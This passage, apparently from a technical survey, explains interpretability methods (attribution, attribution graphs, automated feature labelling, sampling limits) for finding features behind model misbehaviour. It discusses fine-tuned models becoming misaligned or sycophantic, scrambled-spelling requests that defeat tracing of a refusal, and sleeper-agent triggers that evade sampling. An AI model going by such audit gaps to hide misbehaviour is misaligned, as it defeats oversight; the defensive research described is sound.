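Attribution might have found features related to Kobe Bryant whether or not they contributed to the answer. To check this, Templeton and colleagues asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the answer is Boston. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition. The features for California and Los Angeles now had little effect, as expected, because the answer doesn't depend on the state.

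Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens, both attribution and ablation sometimes turned up features for trivia questions or geography in general. They suspect that these features lead the model to name a city instead of continuing the sentence some other way. On some other prompts, the top features mostly represented the model's input or output, with no interesting intermediate steps. The relevant computation may have happened before or after the middle layer, the only one their dictionaries covered.

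### OpenAI's comparison of attribution and activation

The Kobe Bryant example concerns one prompt and one harmless fact. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested attribution on unwanted behaviour in two models and compared it with model diffing, which their colleagues had used on emergent misalignment.

In the first case, OpenAI had fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate health information, and it had become misaligned on other subjects too. The researchers chose prompts to which this model sometimes gave a misaligned answer and sometimes an acceptable one, and collected 35 pairs of answers. For each feature, they calculated

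$$\text{score}_i = \text{average of } \big(\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C')\big) \text{ over all prompt tokens and all pairs}$$

where $\delta_{i,t}$ is the attribution at token $t$, $C$ is the misaligned answer and $C'$ is the acceptable one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ. A feature for medical vocabulary might make both answers more likely by the same amount, and its score would then be zero.

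They kept the 100 features with the highest scores. To get a quick idea of what each feature does, they looked for the words in the model's vocabulary whose directions were most similar to the feature's. For the first two features, the words included "outrage" and "murdering". Others in the top 15 were close to "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral".

For comparison, they made a second list of the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered with each feature on both lists, suppressing it in the misaligned model to see if the answers improved and strengthening it in the aligned model to see if the answers got worse. GPT-5 graded the answers. The attribution list contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and its features had a larger average effect.

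In the second case, the model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers repeated the procedure with 148 pairs of answers. The attribution list again contained more effective features and had a larger average effect.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not find this surprising, because attribution, unlike activity change, selects features for their estimated effect on the behaviour. They expect a wider gap after broader fine-tuning, which would change many features unrelated to the problem. The evidence so far comes from two cases at one company. Still, the steering tests are a separate check on the rankings because they used newly generated answers.

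### One feature behind both problems

The same feature had the highest attribution score in both cases. Steering with it also increased the unwanted behaviour more than steering with any other feature on either list, raising misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature, though different ways of interpreting it suggest different meanings. The words closest to its direction include "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". GPT-5 described the web text that activates it most as lengthy political arguments about policy, ideology and government. When the researchers steered with it, the answers became aggressive and inflammatory, often with violent rhetoric.

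An annotator labelling the feature from its activating text alone would probably have called it something like "political argument", and a researcher searching the labels for misalignment could easily have skipped it. Attribution found it because the method does not depend on labels or on other text.

The researchers have not explained why provocative writing and flattering agreement share a feature. The two problems seem almost opposite, but both may involve going further than the situation justifies.

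### Filtering by effect on the output

The provocative feature shows that the text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to what the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures how often the two differ, and distinguishes input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly influence what the model writes next.

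For each feature, they list the 20 tokens whose probability its direction would raise most if one applied it directly to the model's output. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strengthen the feature a lot. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list and calculate

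$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A token near the top of the ranking has a first factor of almost 1, so the score is roughly the gain in probability.

Two features from Gemma 2 show the difference. One, in layer 8, responds strongly to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

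Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. High input scores were common in the first half of each model, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few features scored high on both. Removing features with an output score below 0.01 eliminated about 60% of the features and substantially increased how often steering produced the intended words. Removing features at random did not help.

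They then tested the filter on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B using AxBench, Wu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark for steering methods. A language model rates each steered answer on whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions, and the score combines the three ratings.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
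| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two to three times the scores AxBench reported. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered scores differ from AxBench's because they had to sample their own instructions, or because ratings by a language model are unstable.

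*From Input to Output* (2026) found less benefit from the output filter when testing it on 500 pairs of concepts and features from a smaller Gemma model. The paper's own filter uses a language model to judge each feature by both the text that activates it and the effect of strengthening it. This filter did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter. If both percentages describe the same measure, the output score did about 6% worse than no filter.

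The output score needs one run of the model per feature, so it is most practical after a method that needs less compute has shortened the list. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) shortens the list to the 300 features that are active much more often on prompts for a given task than on neutral prompts. It then strengthens each one and discards those that barely change the model's predictions. This second step counts changes in the probability of any token, so a feature doesn't need characteristic words to pass. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing the features that scored highest on activity statistics alone repeatedly failed to give the best steering.

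Discarding every feature with a low output score would be risky for safety work. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both of Arad and colleagues' measures, and Templeton and colleagues chose a middle layer because they expected it to contain abstract features. A feature for planning to deceive might affect the answer only through later features and have no typical words of its own.

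### From single features to attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how influential features work together, which a list of them doesn't. It maps the features that were active on one prompt and the connections between them, and researchers can use it to identify a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph by starting from the token the model produced and working backwards to the prompt. A connection's strength is the first feature's activation times a weight for its effect on the second. The researchers hold fixed how the model moves information between tokens on that prompt, so that the connections into a feature add up to its total input.

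The full graph is far too large to read, so they prune it. They first rescale the connections into each feature so that their absolute sizes add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of these shares, the influence of every feature on every other through chains of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

Suppose the answer "Austin" gets 70% of its input from a Texas feature and 30% from a capital feature, and the Texas feature gets 80% of its input from a Dallas feature. The Dallas feature then has an influence of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on the answer, even though the two are not directly connected.

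Ameisen and colleagues sort the features by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of it. They then keep the connections that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and one connection in 500. They say the thresholds are arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the graphs manageable. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect, but keeps the connections that account for 95%. A connection in one group's graph could therefore be missing from the other's.

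A pruned graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers usually gather similar features into groups, such as one for Texas, then describe how the groups interact. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often see the key mechanisms in less than ten minutes and the overall picture in one to two hours, though testing this understanding takes longer.

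Ameisen and colleagues tested on 20 prompts whether influence predicts the effect of removing a feature from the real model. Influence predicted the change in the output better than direct connections alone or activation did. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later, because errors accumulate across layers.

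### The prompt decides which circuit appears

An attribution graph covers one prompt and the output the researcher traces back from. The California feature mattered when Templeton and colleagues asked the model for a state capital, but hardly mattered when they asked for a sporting rival. A researcher who studied only the second prompt would have had no reason to annotate that feature.

A model can use different features to give the same answer to different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all 12. A circuit traced from one of these prompts would therefore show only part of how the model comes to write "during".

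The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's absence can explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them, so the graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show them. To find these suppressed features, Ameisen and colleagues compared that question with one about the invented name "Michael Batkin" and looked for features that were active on at least one of the questions.

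A revealing prompt is easier to find when the researcher already knows what to ask. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) instead starts from 57 failures of small Qwen models on benchmarks for following instructions, programming and mathematics, and analyses the graphs for 23 of them in detail. The structure of the graphs did not separate the failures into clear types, so researchers probably can't group failures by the shape of their graphs and read only one graph from each group.

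### How often the graphs help

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this share hard to measure. If failures take as long as successes, a researcher spending two hours on each graph would get about one useful circuit per working day. The published case studies all come from the successful quarter, and even in those, Lindsey and colleagues say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

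Ameisen and colleagues describe some of the failures. When they asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depends on which tokens the model attends to, which the graph doesn't explain.

Tracing also failed when the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and mixed capitals, for password-stealing malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, which represent activity that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Error nodes have no label and no inputs, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who try to get around a model's rules often write in unusual ways.

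Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for openly available models. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs.

Other researchers have tried to automate the slow work of grouping and labelling. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes clustering features to reduce the labelling people have to do. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole sequence, from tracing the circuit to describing each group in words, and its experiments use the model's own neurons instead of dictionary features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for the grouping and suggests that researchers could search many graphs for interesting ones without choosing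 a behaviour in advance. The paper covers only one model and a limited set of tasks. Its grouping also ignores the connections between features and doesn't work backwards from the output the way people often do.

These tools reduce the time spent on each graph, but faster labelling doesn't help when a graph is missing the important step. To explain more than a quarter of prompts, researchers would also need dictionaries with smaller errors and a way to include attention.

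### When the estimate is wrong

Attribution assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as the feature is removed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that this assumption can fail badly when the model's response has levelled off. Suppose part of the output follows the S-shaped sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and a feature has pushed $z$ from 0 to 6. The curve's slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated effect of removing the feature is 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015. The true effect is about 0.5, so a feature that is entirely responsible for the result would look unimportant.

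One remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the current value and the baseline. This takes more compute because the researcher has to run the model at each point. For a short list of features, ablation gives the exact effect, but it can't recover a feature whose low score kept it off the list.

Dictionaries can introduce a different error. A TopK dictionary keeps a fixed number of features per token, so a small change can push one feature out and let another in. The new feature's strength jumps from zero to near the cutoff, and a standard attribution graph doesn't predict this jump. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in small Pythia models. In 74% to 89% of cases, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer. Most of the change in feature strengths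 came from features that entered or left the active set.

Li's correction adds the predicted changes to every feature and then selects the top ones again. On one pair of dictionaries, the typical error fell from 0.74 to 0.12, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But when Li used the corrected strengths to predict the model's choice of verb, as in "the keys are", the predictions became less accurate. The features that enter and leave the selection add up to a larger change than the model itself makes. Some of the jumps therefore seem to come from the dictionary rather than the model, so a graph that describes the features more accurately can still be worse at describing the model's behaviour.

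### Behaviour that never occurs in the sample

Sandboxes and attribution can trace only behaviour that occurs. Malware may wait for a certain date, or check for signs of a virtual machine and do nothing if it finds them. The XZ backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools, so an analyst who ran it under one of them would have had no suspicious call to trace.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing needed prompts on which their models misbehaved only sometimes. This requirement is practical when the misbehaviour is frequent. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 10,000, a researcher who samples 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and collecting 35 bad answers would take about 350,000 samples. Sampling a sleeper agent without its trigger would never produce enough bad answers.

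A researcher could write the bad answer by hand and calculate attribution for it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise against relying on such text and think attribution works best on completions the model has produced. Scores for a handwritten answer show which active features make that text more or less likely, but the model might never write it.

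## Cheap labels for everything, close study for a few

A researcher who has no suspicious answer to trace back from can still search a dictionary by topic if every feature has a label, and language models can write labels very cheaply. People then study a shortlist, reading more of the text that activates each feature and running steering tests. Similarly, reverse engineers use FLIRT and capa to check every function automatically, and read only a few closely.

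### How a language model writes a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for labelling features:

1. They run the model on ten million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, they choose 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it.
3. They mark the activating tokens, list their strengths, and ask a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of the pattern.
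4. They give this description to a language model along with other passages, and test whether it can tell which ones activate the feature.

The choice of passages affects the label. For one feature, the 40 strongest passages led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of strengths led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it predicted the feature's activity much better. For another feature, the strongest passages led to a good label about food and leftovers, while the wider sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles that barely predicted the feature's activity. On average, the wider sample worked slightly better.

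Rare features may not appear in enough passages to be labelled. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of features activated at most 200 times in the ten million tokens, and 15% never activated. With text closer to what the dictionary was trained on, these shares fell to 15% and 1%. A researcher looking for something unusual therefore needs to check that the labelling text contained it.

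### Testing the label

Paulo and colleagues compare several ways to score a label:

- **Detection:** a language model reads the label and decides which of several passages activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the passages have some tokens marked, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.
- **Simulation:** the language model predicts the feature's strength at every token. This is the older method.
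- **Embedding:** a small model turns the label and the passages into vectors and measures how similar they are.
- **Surprisal:** the researchers check whether the label makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict.

Detection and fuzzing can disagree. One feature's label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The label described the right kind of word but was too vague about where the word appears.

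The researchers also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted the text. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The correlations for the other two methods were close to 0.3.

### What it costs

Writing the labels costs far less than testing them. This table scales the estimates by Paulo and colleagues to a million features, with 100 test passages per feature.

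| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Write the labels | $200 | not given |
| Detection | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

Embedding costs about $500 per million features. Safe-SAIL's division of text into segments is another way to make testing cheaper.

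A more recent paper, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026), estimates that labelling and testing one feature costs $0.0235, or $23,500 per million features. This assumes GPT-5.2 for the label, GPT-5 mini for the tests, and OpenAI's prices from January 2026. The figure for a label, detection and fuzzing from Llama is lower, at $12,840 per million, but the two figures cover different tests, so they don't show that prices have risen.

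At these rates, labelling the 12 million alive features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost $2,400 without tests, about $154,000 with detection and fuzzing tests, or $282,000 at the 2026 rate. Even the highest figure is much less than a million hours of human reading would cost. The cheapest approach is to label everything and test only the labels that make the shortlist.

Chen and colleagues recommend skipping most of the labels too. They first use attribution to find the features that matter for a particular task, then label only those. For one of their dictionaries, which has 524,288 features for Llama 3.2 1B, labelling and testing everything would cost about $12,300. Keeping the 100 most important feature activations on each of 2,000 prompts left about 4,400 different features, which would cost $103 to label and test. This makes sense when the researcher already has a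 task to study, but someone who doesn't know what to look for still needs labels for the whole dictionary.

### How good the labels are

Machine-written labels score about as well as human ones on the usual tests. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama's labels had a median score of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels that people wrote for 100 features scored 0.75 and 0.74, and randomly assigned labels scored 0.51, about chance level.

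A manual check in *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results. It covered 200 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for Gemma 3 27B, along with their Neuronpedia labels. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly shared no clear pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. The check covered only one dictionary, and the result depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a clear pattern. Stronger models may also write better labels. Neuronpedia hosts some from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes as higher quality than the default ones from GPT-4o-mini.

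Meng and colleagues trained a model to label features without any passages. They added each feature's direction to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and trained its later layers to produce the label. In two random samples of features not seen in training, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% to 56% of the time. The researchers had already removed features without a clear pattern from these samples, so the method has not been shown to help with the other 155.

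A high score can also be easier to get than it looks. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features. In 91% of the activating passages, the feature is strongest on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.98, while the language models scored 0.84. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so the test used marks rebuilt from the software. With the marks on non-activating passages placed at random instead, the rule still scored 0.88.

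The language models may not have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed the rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. A simple check is to shuffle the labels between features and see whether the score falls to chance, as it did for the random labels in the tests by Paulo and colleagues.

An accurate label may also fit many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, estimates that the average label provides 70% of the information needed to identify its feature. Picking one feature out of 16,384 takes 14 yes-or-no answers, so at that rate a label would leave about four unanswered, with about 18 features still possible. Detection doesn't penalise shared labels, because it tests each label on its own. *DECODE* (2026) similarly warns that scoring features one at a time misses cases where several features share a concept.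 Shared labels do little harm in a first search, which returns the whole group, but the researcher still has to find out which member affects the model's behaviour.

### What the label leaves out

Paulo and colleagues found that labels were less accurate for weaker activations, and that accuracy fell fastest for labels written only from the passages that activated a feature most strongly. A feature labelled "threats of violence" might therefore be weakly active on a lot of text unrelated to threats.

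Most labels also say nothing about what the feature causes. OpenAI's "provocative" feature, whose activating text was mostly political argument, is one example. Paulo and colleagues found another in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. To label such features, they show a language model which next tokens become more likely when they strengthen the feature. They then score the label $z$ by how much easier it is to guess from steered text than from ordinary text:

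$$S = \text{average of } \big(\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big)$$

Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. Discarding every feature with a poor ordinary label would therefore remove some whose effects are easy to describe.

A label can also be accurate for every passage that activates a feature and still mislead people about passages that don't. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful requests" is active only on harmful requests, but misses half of them. Someone who sees that the feature is inactive on a request may wrongly conclude that the request is harmless.

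Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and ask for ten new ones with the same meaning. They don't show it the label, so a bad label can't affect the result. The feature's sensitivity is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{new passages that activate the feature}}{\text{new passages written}}$$

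In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features that could be tested had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Each feature's sensitivity was estimated from only ten passages, so the estimates are rough. A feature that responds to 70% of relevant text would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 lowest scores are harder to explain by chance.

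The new passages were not the problem. People who didn't know which passages had activated a feature rated 79% of 62 failed passages "indistinguishable" from the feature's other examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. A feature for mathematics may be inactive on a passage about algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature. Tian and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, so adding features can make the average feature a less reliable detector.

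Low sensitivity could be more common among rare features. Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of their initial 10,000 features, because the others were too rare or stopped responding when the researchers shortened the passages. However, some rare features may be meant to respond to exact wording, as *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out, and a paraphrase would then be an unfair test.

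### A screening example

Even a good label filter returns mostly irrelevant features when relevant ones are rare. Suppose a hypothetical dictionary has 12 million features, of which 1,000 are relevant to safety, and a language model uses the labels to select 80% of the relevant features and 0.1% of the others. It would select 800 relevant features and about 12,000 irrelevant ones.

The filter finds 800 relevant features. It also selects 0.1% of the 11,999,000 irrelevant ones, or about 12,000. The researcher gets a list of 12,800 features, of which 6% are relevant. Reading them at five minutes each takes about 1,070 hours, or just over half a working year.

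This table shows what happens when the filter gets better or worse:

| Relevant features found | False-positive rate | Features on the list | Share relevant | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (80%) | 0.1% | 12,800 | 6% | 1,070 hours |
| 500 (50%) | 0.1% | 12,500 | 4% | 1,040 hours |
| 200 (20%) | 0.1% | 12,200 | 2% | 1,020 hours |
| 800 (80%) | 0.01% | 2,000 | 40% | 170 hours |
| 800 (80%) | 1% | 120,800 | 0.7% | 10,070 hours |

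Reading time depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, so the researcher would probably not notice a drop in recall, the share of relevant features that the filter finds, from the length of the list. If recall falls from 80% to 20%, the list gets only 5% shorter, but the number of missed features rises from 200 to 800.

A recall of 80% may be optimistic. In the sample that Meng and colleagues checked, only about half of the features with a clear pattern had an accurate label. If a filter needs an accurate label to recognise a relevant feature, its recall would be around 50% at best. Recall could be higher if the filter also works with slightly wrong labels, since these might still mention the right topic.

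Measuring recall directly is difficult because the researcher would need a set of relevant features that didn't come from the filter. If one feature in 12,000 is relevant, finding 50 relevant ones by random sampling would mean reading about 600,000 features, which would take 50,000 hours. It is faster to check whether the filter selects relevant features that attribution or steering has already identified. Those features may be easier to find than the rest, so this check could overestimate recall.

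A second automatic test can shorten the list. If it keeps 90% of the relevant features and removes 90% of the others, 1,920 features remain, 720 of them relevant, and reading them takes 160 hours. The second test should use different evidence, such as contrast pairs, because another test of the same labels would repeat many of their errors. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a possible middle stage, in which a language model proposes a label, writes passages to test it, checks them against the feature's real activations and revises the label, by default up to three times.

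### Choosing what to study

Deciding which features to study is a problem of dividing a limited budget. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is relevant, $v_i$ the value of studying it if it is, and $c_i$ the cost of the study. With a total budget $B$, the researcher wants to choose a set of features $S$ that makes

$$\sum_{i \in S} p_i v_i \quad \text{as large as possible, with} \quad \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le B$$

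If each study uses only a small part of the budget, a good rule is to rank the features by $p_i v_i / c_i$ and work down the list. Here are three invented features:

| Feature | Probability | Value | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to deceive | 0.05 | 100 | 5 hours | 1.0 |
| Flattery | 0.30 | 10 | 2 hours | 1.5 |
| Rude language | 0.60 | 2 | 1 hour | 1.2 |

The researcher would study flattery first and deception last. If they valued understanding deception at 200 instead of 100, its score would double and it would come first.

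The money and time required is the best measured of the three quantities. There are published prices for labels and tests, and Vetter and colleagues timed their steering tests. Human reading time is still an assumption.

Researchers have some evidence about how likely a feature selected by label is to affect a behaviour they already know how to test. In Vetter and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned models, 25 of the 126 features selected by label (about 20%) caused misalignment. Researchers can infer little from this rate about a search for an unknown problem, where nobody knows how many relevant features there are.

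The values are mostly guesses. In related work, Chen and colleagues measured how much of a model's ability to choose the right name in a sentence remains when they keep only some features. On a scale where the full model scores 1, their basic method's top 100 feature activations per prompt scored 0.34 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.39 for Gemma 2 2B. The top 800 scored 0.76 and 0.90. These scores measure the value of a set of features for one narrow task, but not for safety.

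The same experiments show that the values can't just be added up. One Llama feature, which responds to words that start with J, ranked just below the cutoff on its own but strengthened the effect of another feature for given names. When Chen and colleagues took such pairs into account, 50 feature activations reproduced the model's predictions about as well as 75 chosen separately. Two features can also overlap, in which case studying the second adds less. A researcher who ranks features one at a time will therefore undervalue some that matter only in combination, and may study the same thing twice.

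## What the unread features can hide

Even a careful choice of features leaves almost all of a large dictionary unread. Suppose a researcher has studied a few thousand of the 12 million alive features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and found nothing alarming. Something alarming could still be in a feature that nobody studied. The model could also represent something dangerous for which the dictionary has no feature, and reading more features would not reveal it.

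### What a clean random sample shows

Suppose the researcher picks 1,000 of the 12 million features at random, studies each one, and finds none of them concerning. If a share $p$ of all the features is concerning, the chance of such a clean sample is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

A researcher who reads 1,000 features chosen at random from 12 million may find none that are concerning. If one feature in a thousand were concerning, this would happen 37% of the time. If 0.3% were concerning, it would happen only 5% of the time, so the researcher can rule out shares above 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The 12 million features could still include as many as 36,000 concerning ones.

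For a sample of $n$ features, setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives a limit on $p$ of about $3/n$, so reading ten times as many features cuts the limit to about a tenth. The last column of this table assumes five minutes per feature.

| Random features read, none concerning | Highest share not ruled out | Number out of 12 million | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 36,000 | 83 hours |
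| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,600 | 830 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 360 | 8,300 hours |

Ruling out even a single concerning feature takes far longer. The chance that a random sample includes a particular feature equals the fraction of the dictionary sampled, so 95% confidence requires reading 95% of the dictionary, or 11.4 million features, which would take 950,000 hours.

The figure of 36,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But the researcher should also expect a clean sample if the problem is real but rare. In the earlier screening example, 1,000 of the 12 million features were relevant to safety. A random sample of 1,000 features would include none of them 92% of the time.

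The calculation also assumes that the researcher recognises every concerning feature in the sample. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%, or 72,000 features. They could easily miss a feature like OpenAI's "provocative" one, whose effect was hard to guess from the text that activated it.

### Why a shortlist gives no such limit

The formula works only if every feature was equally likely to be in the sample. Label filters, model diffing and attribution don't meet this condition, because they are designed to select certain features for reading and exclude the rest.

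Suppose the researcher reads 1,000 features whose labels mention lying and finds that none of them affects whether the model lies. This is good evidence about features with such labels, but not about the rest of the 12 million. A feature labelled "political argument" could affect whether the model lies, and the researcher would have missed it because its label doesn't mention lying.

Shortlists are still much better for finding relevant features. In the screening example, 1,000 features from the filter's list would include about 60 relevant ones, while 1,000 random features would include 0.08 on average. A researcher can also read 1,000 random features from those the filter rejected. This adds 83 hours to the 1,070 needed to read the list and, if none of the sampled features is relevant, gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of rejected features that are relevant.

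The researcher could also sample at random while favouring features that look suspicious. If every feature has a known, nonzero chance of selection, they can correct for the uneven chances afterwards. A ranking with a cutoff doesn't allow this correction, because everything below the cutoff has no chance of being selected.

### Concepts without a feature

All of these calculations count features in the dictionary, so they miss anything that the dictionary lacks. To see how complete their dictionaries were, Templeton and colleagues looked for features for every member of a family of concepts:

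1. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features with the highest strength on the last token.
2. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write a label for each of the five.
3. A person judged whether any of the labels specifically picked out the concept. A label about physicists of the mid-20th century would not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" just would.

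Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. London has 32 boroughs, so they found no feature for roughly 13 that the model knew about.

The true share could be somewhat higher, because the test would miss a borough's feature if it ranked sixth on the phrase or had a poor label. Rare concepts are hard to match with features in other models too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search in a vision model for a feature that responds to birds with purple underparts. None of the four images the search returned showed such a bird.

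Anything that the model represents only outside the middle layer is also missing from all three Claude dictionaries.

### The billion-feature estimate

Whether a concept has a feature depends heavily on how often it appears in text. Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always have a feature, while those that appear rarely usually don't. Templeton and colleagues measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 of each. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings and counted each name in text similar to what the SAEs were trained on. The counts are approximate because a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

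In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at about the same point:

$$\text{frequency} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of alive features}}$$

The measured threshold was consistently slightly lower than the one the formula gives, which is about one mention per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and about one per 12 million for the largest. By the same formula, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features, some 80 times as many as the largest one has.

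Such a dictionary would also need more training text. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn a feature for it, the amount of text required grows in proportion to the number of features. With a hypothetical requirement of 1,000 examples, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a trillion tokens to learn.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law. In many collections, the $n$th most common item appears about $1/n$ as often as the most common one. If a dictionary has room for $N$ concepts and learns the common ones first, the rarest concept it learns would therefore have a frequency proportional to $1/N$, as these dictionaries appear to show. Rarer concepts are also less likely to produce the same feature when researchers retrain with a different seed, and *Position* (2025) reports that this relationship is stronger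 in larger dictionaries.

Nobody knows how many features a complete dictionary would need. In a forum discussion of the Claude study, one commenter roughly estimated 500 million for a model with 70 billion parameters, assuming that the model has memorised about 6 billion bits of information and that each feature accounts for 12 bits. The commenter doubted that SAEs would still work at that scale. Claude 3 Sonnet's size isn't public, so the estimate may not apply to it, but 12 million features would be only 2.4% of 500 million.

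Many subjects that interest safety researchers, such as lying and betrayal, are common in ordinary text and so should have features. A sleeper agent's trigger is more worrying, because it might be a phrase that ordinary text never contains and so might have no feature.

### Why explained variance can't settle the question

A dictionary can lack features for rare concepts even when its reconstructions account for almost all of the variance in the activations, because explained variance is an average over all tokens and rare concepts hardly affect it.

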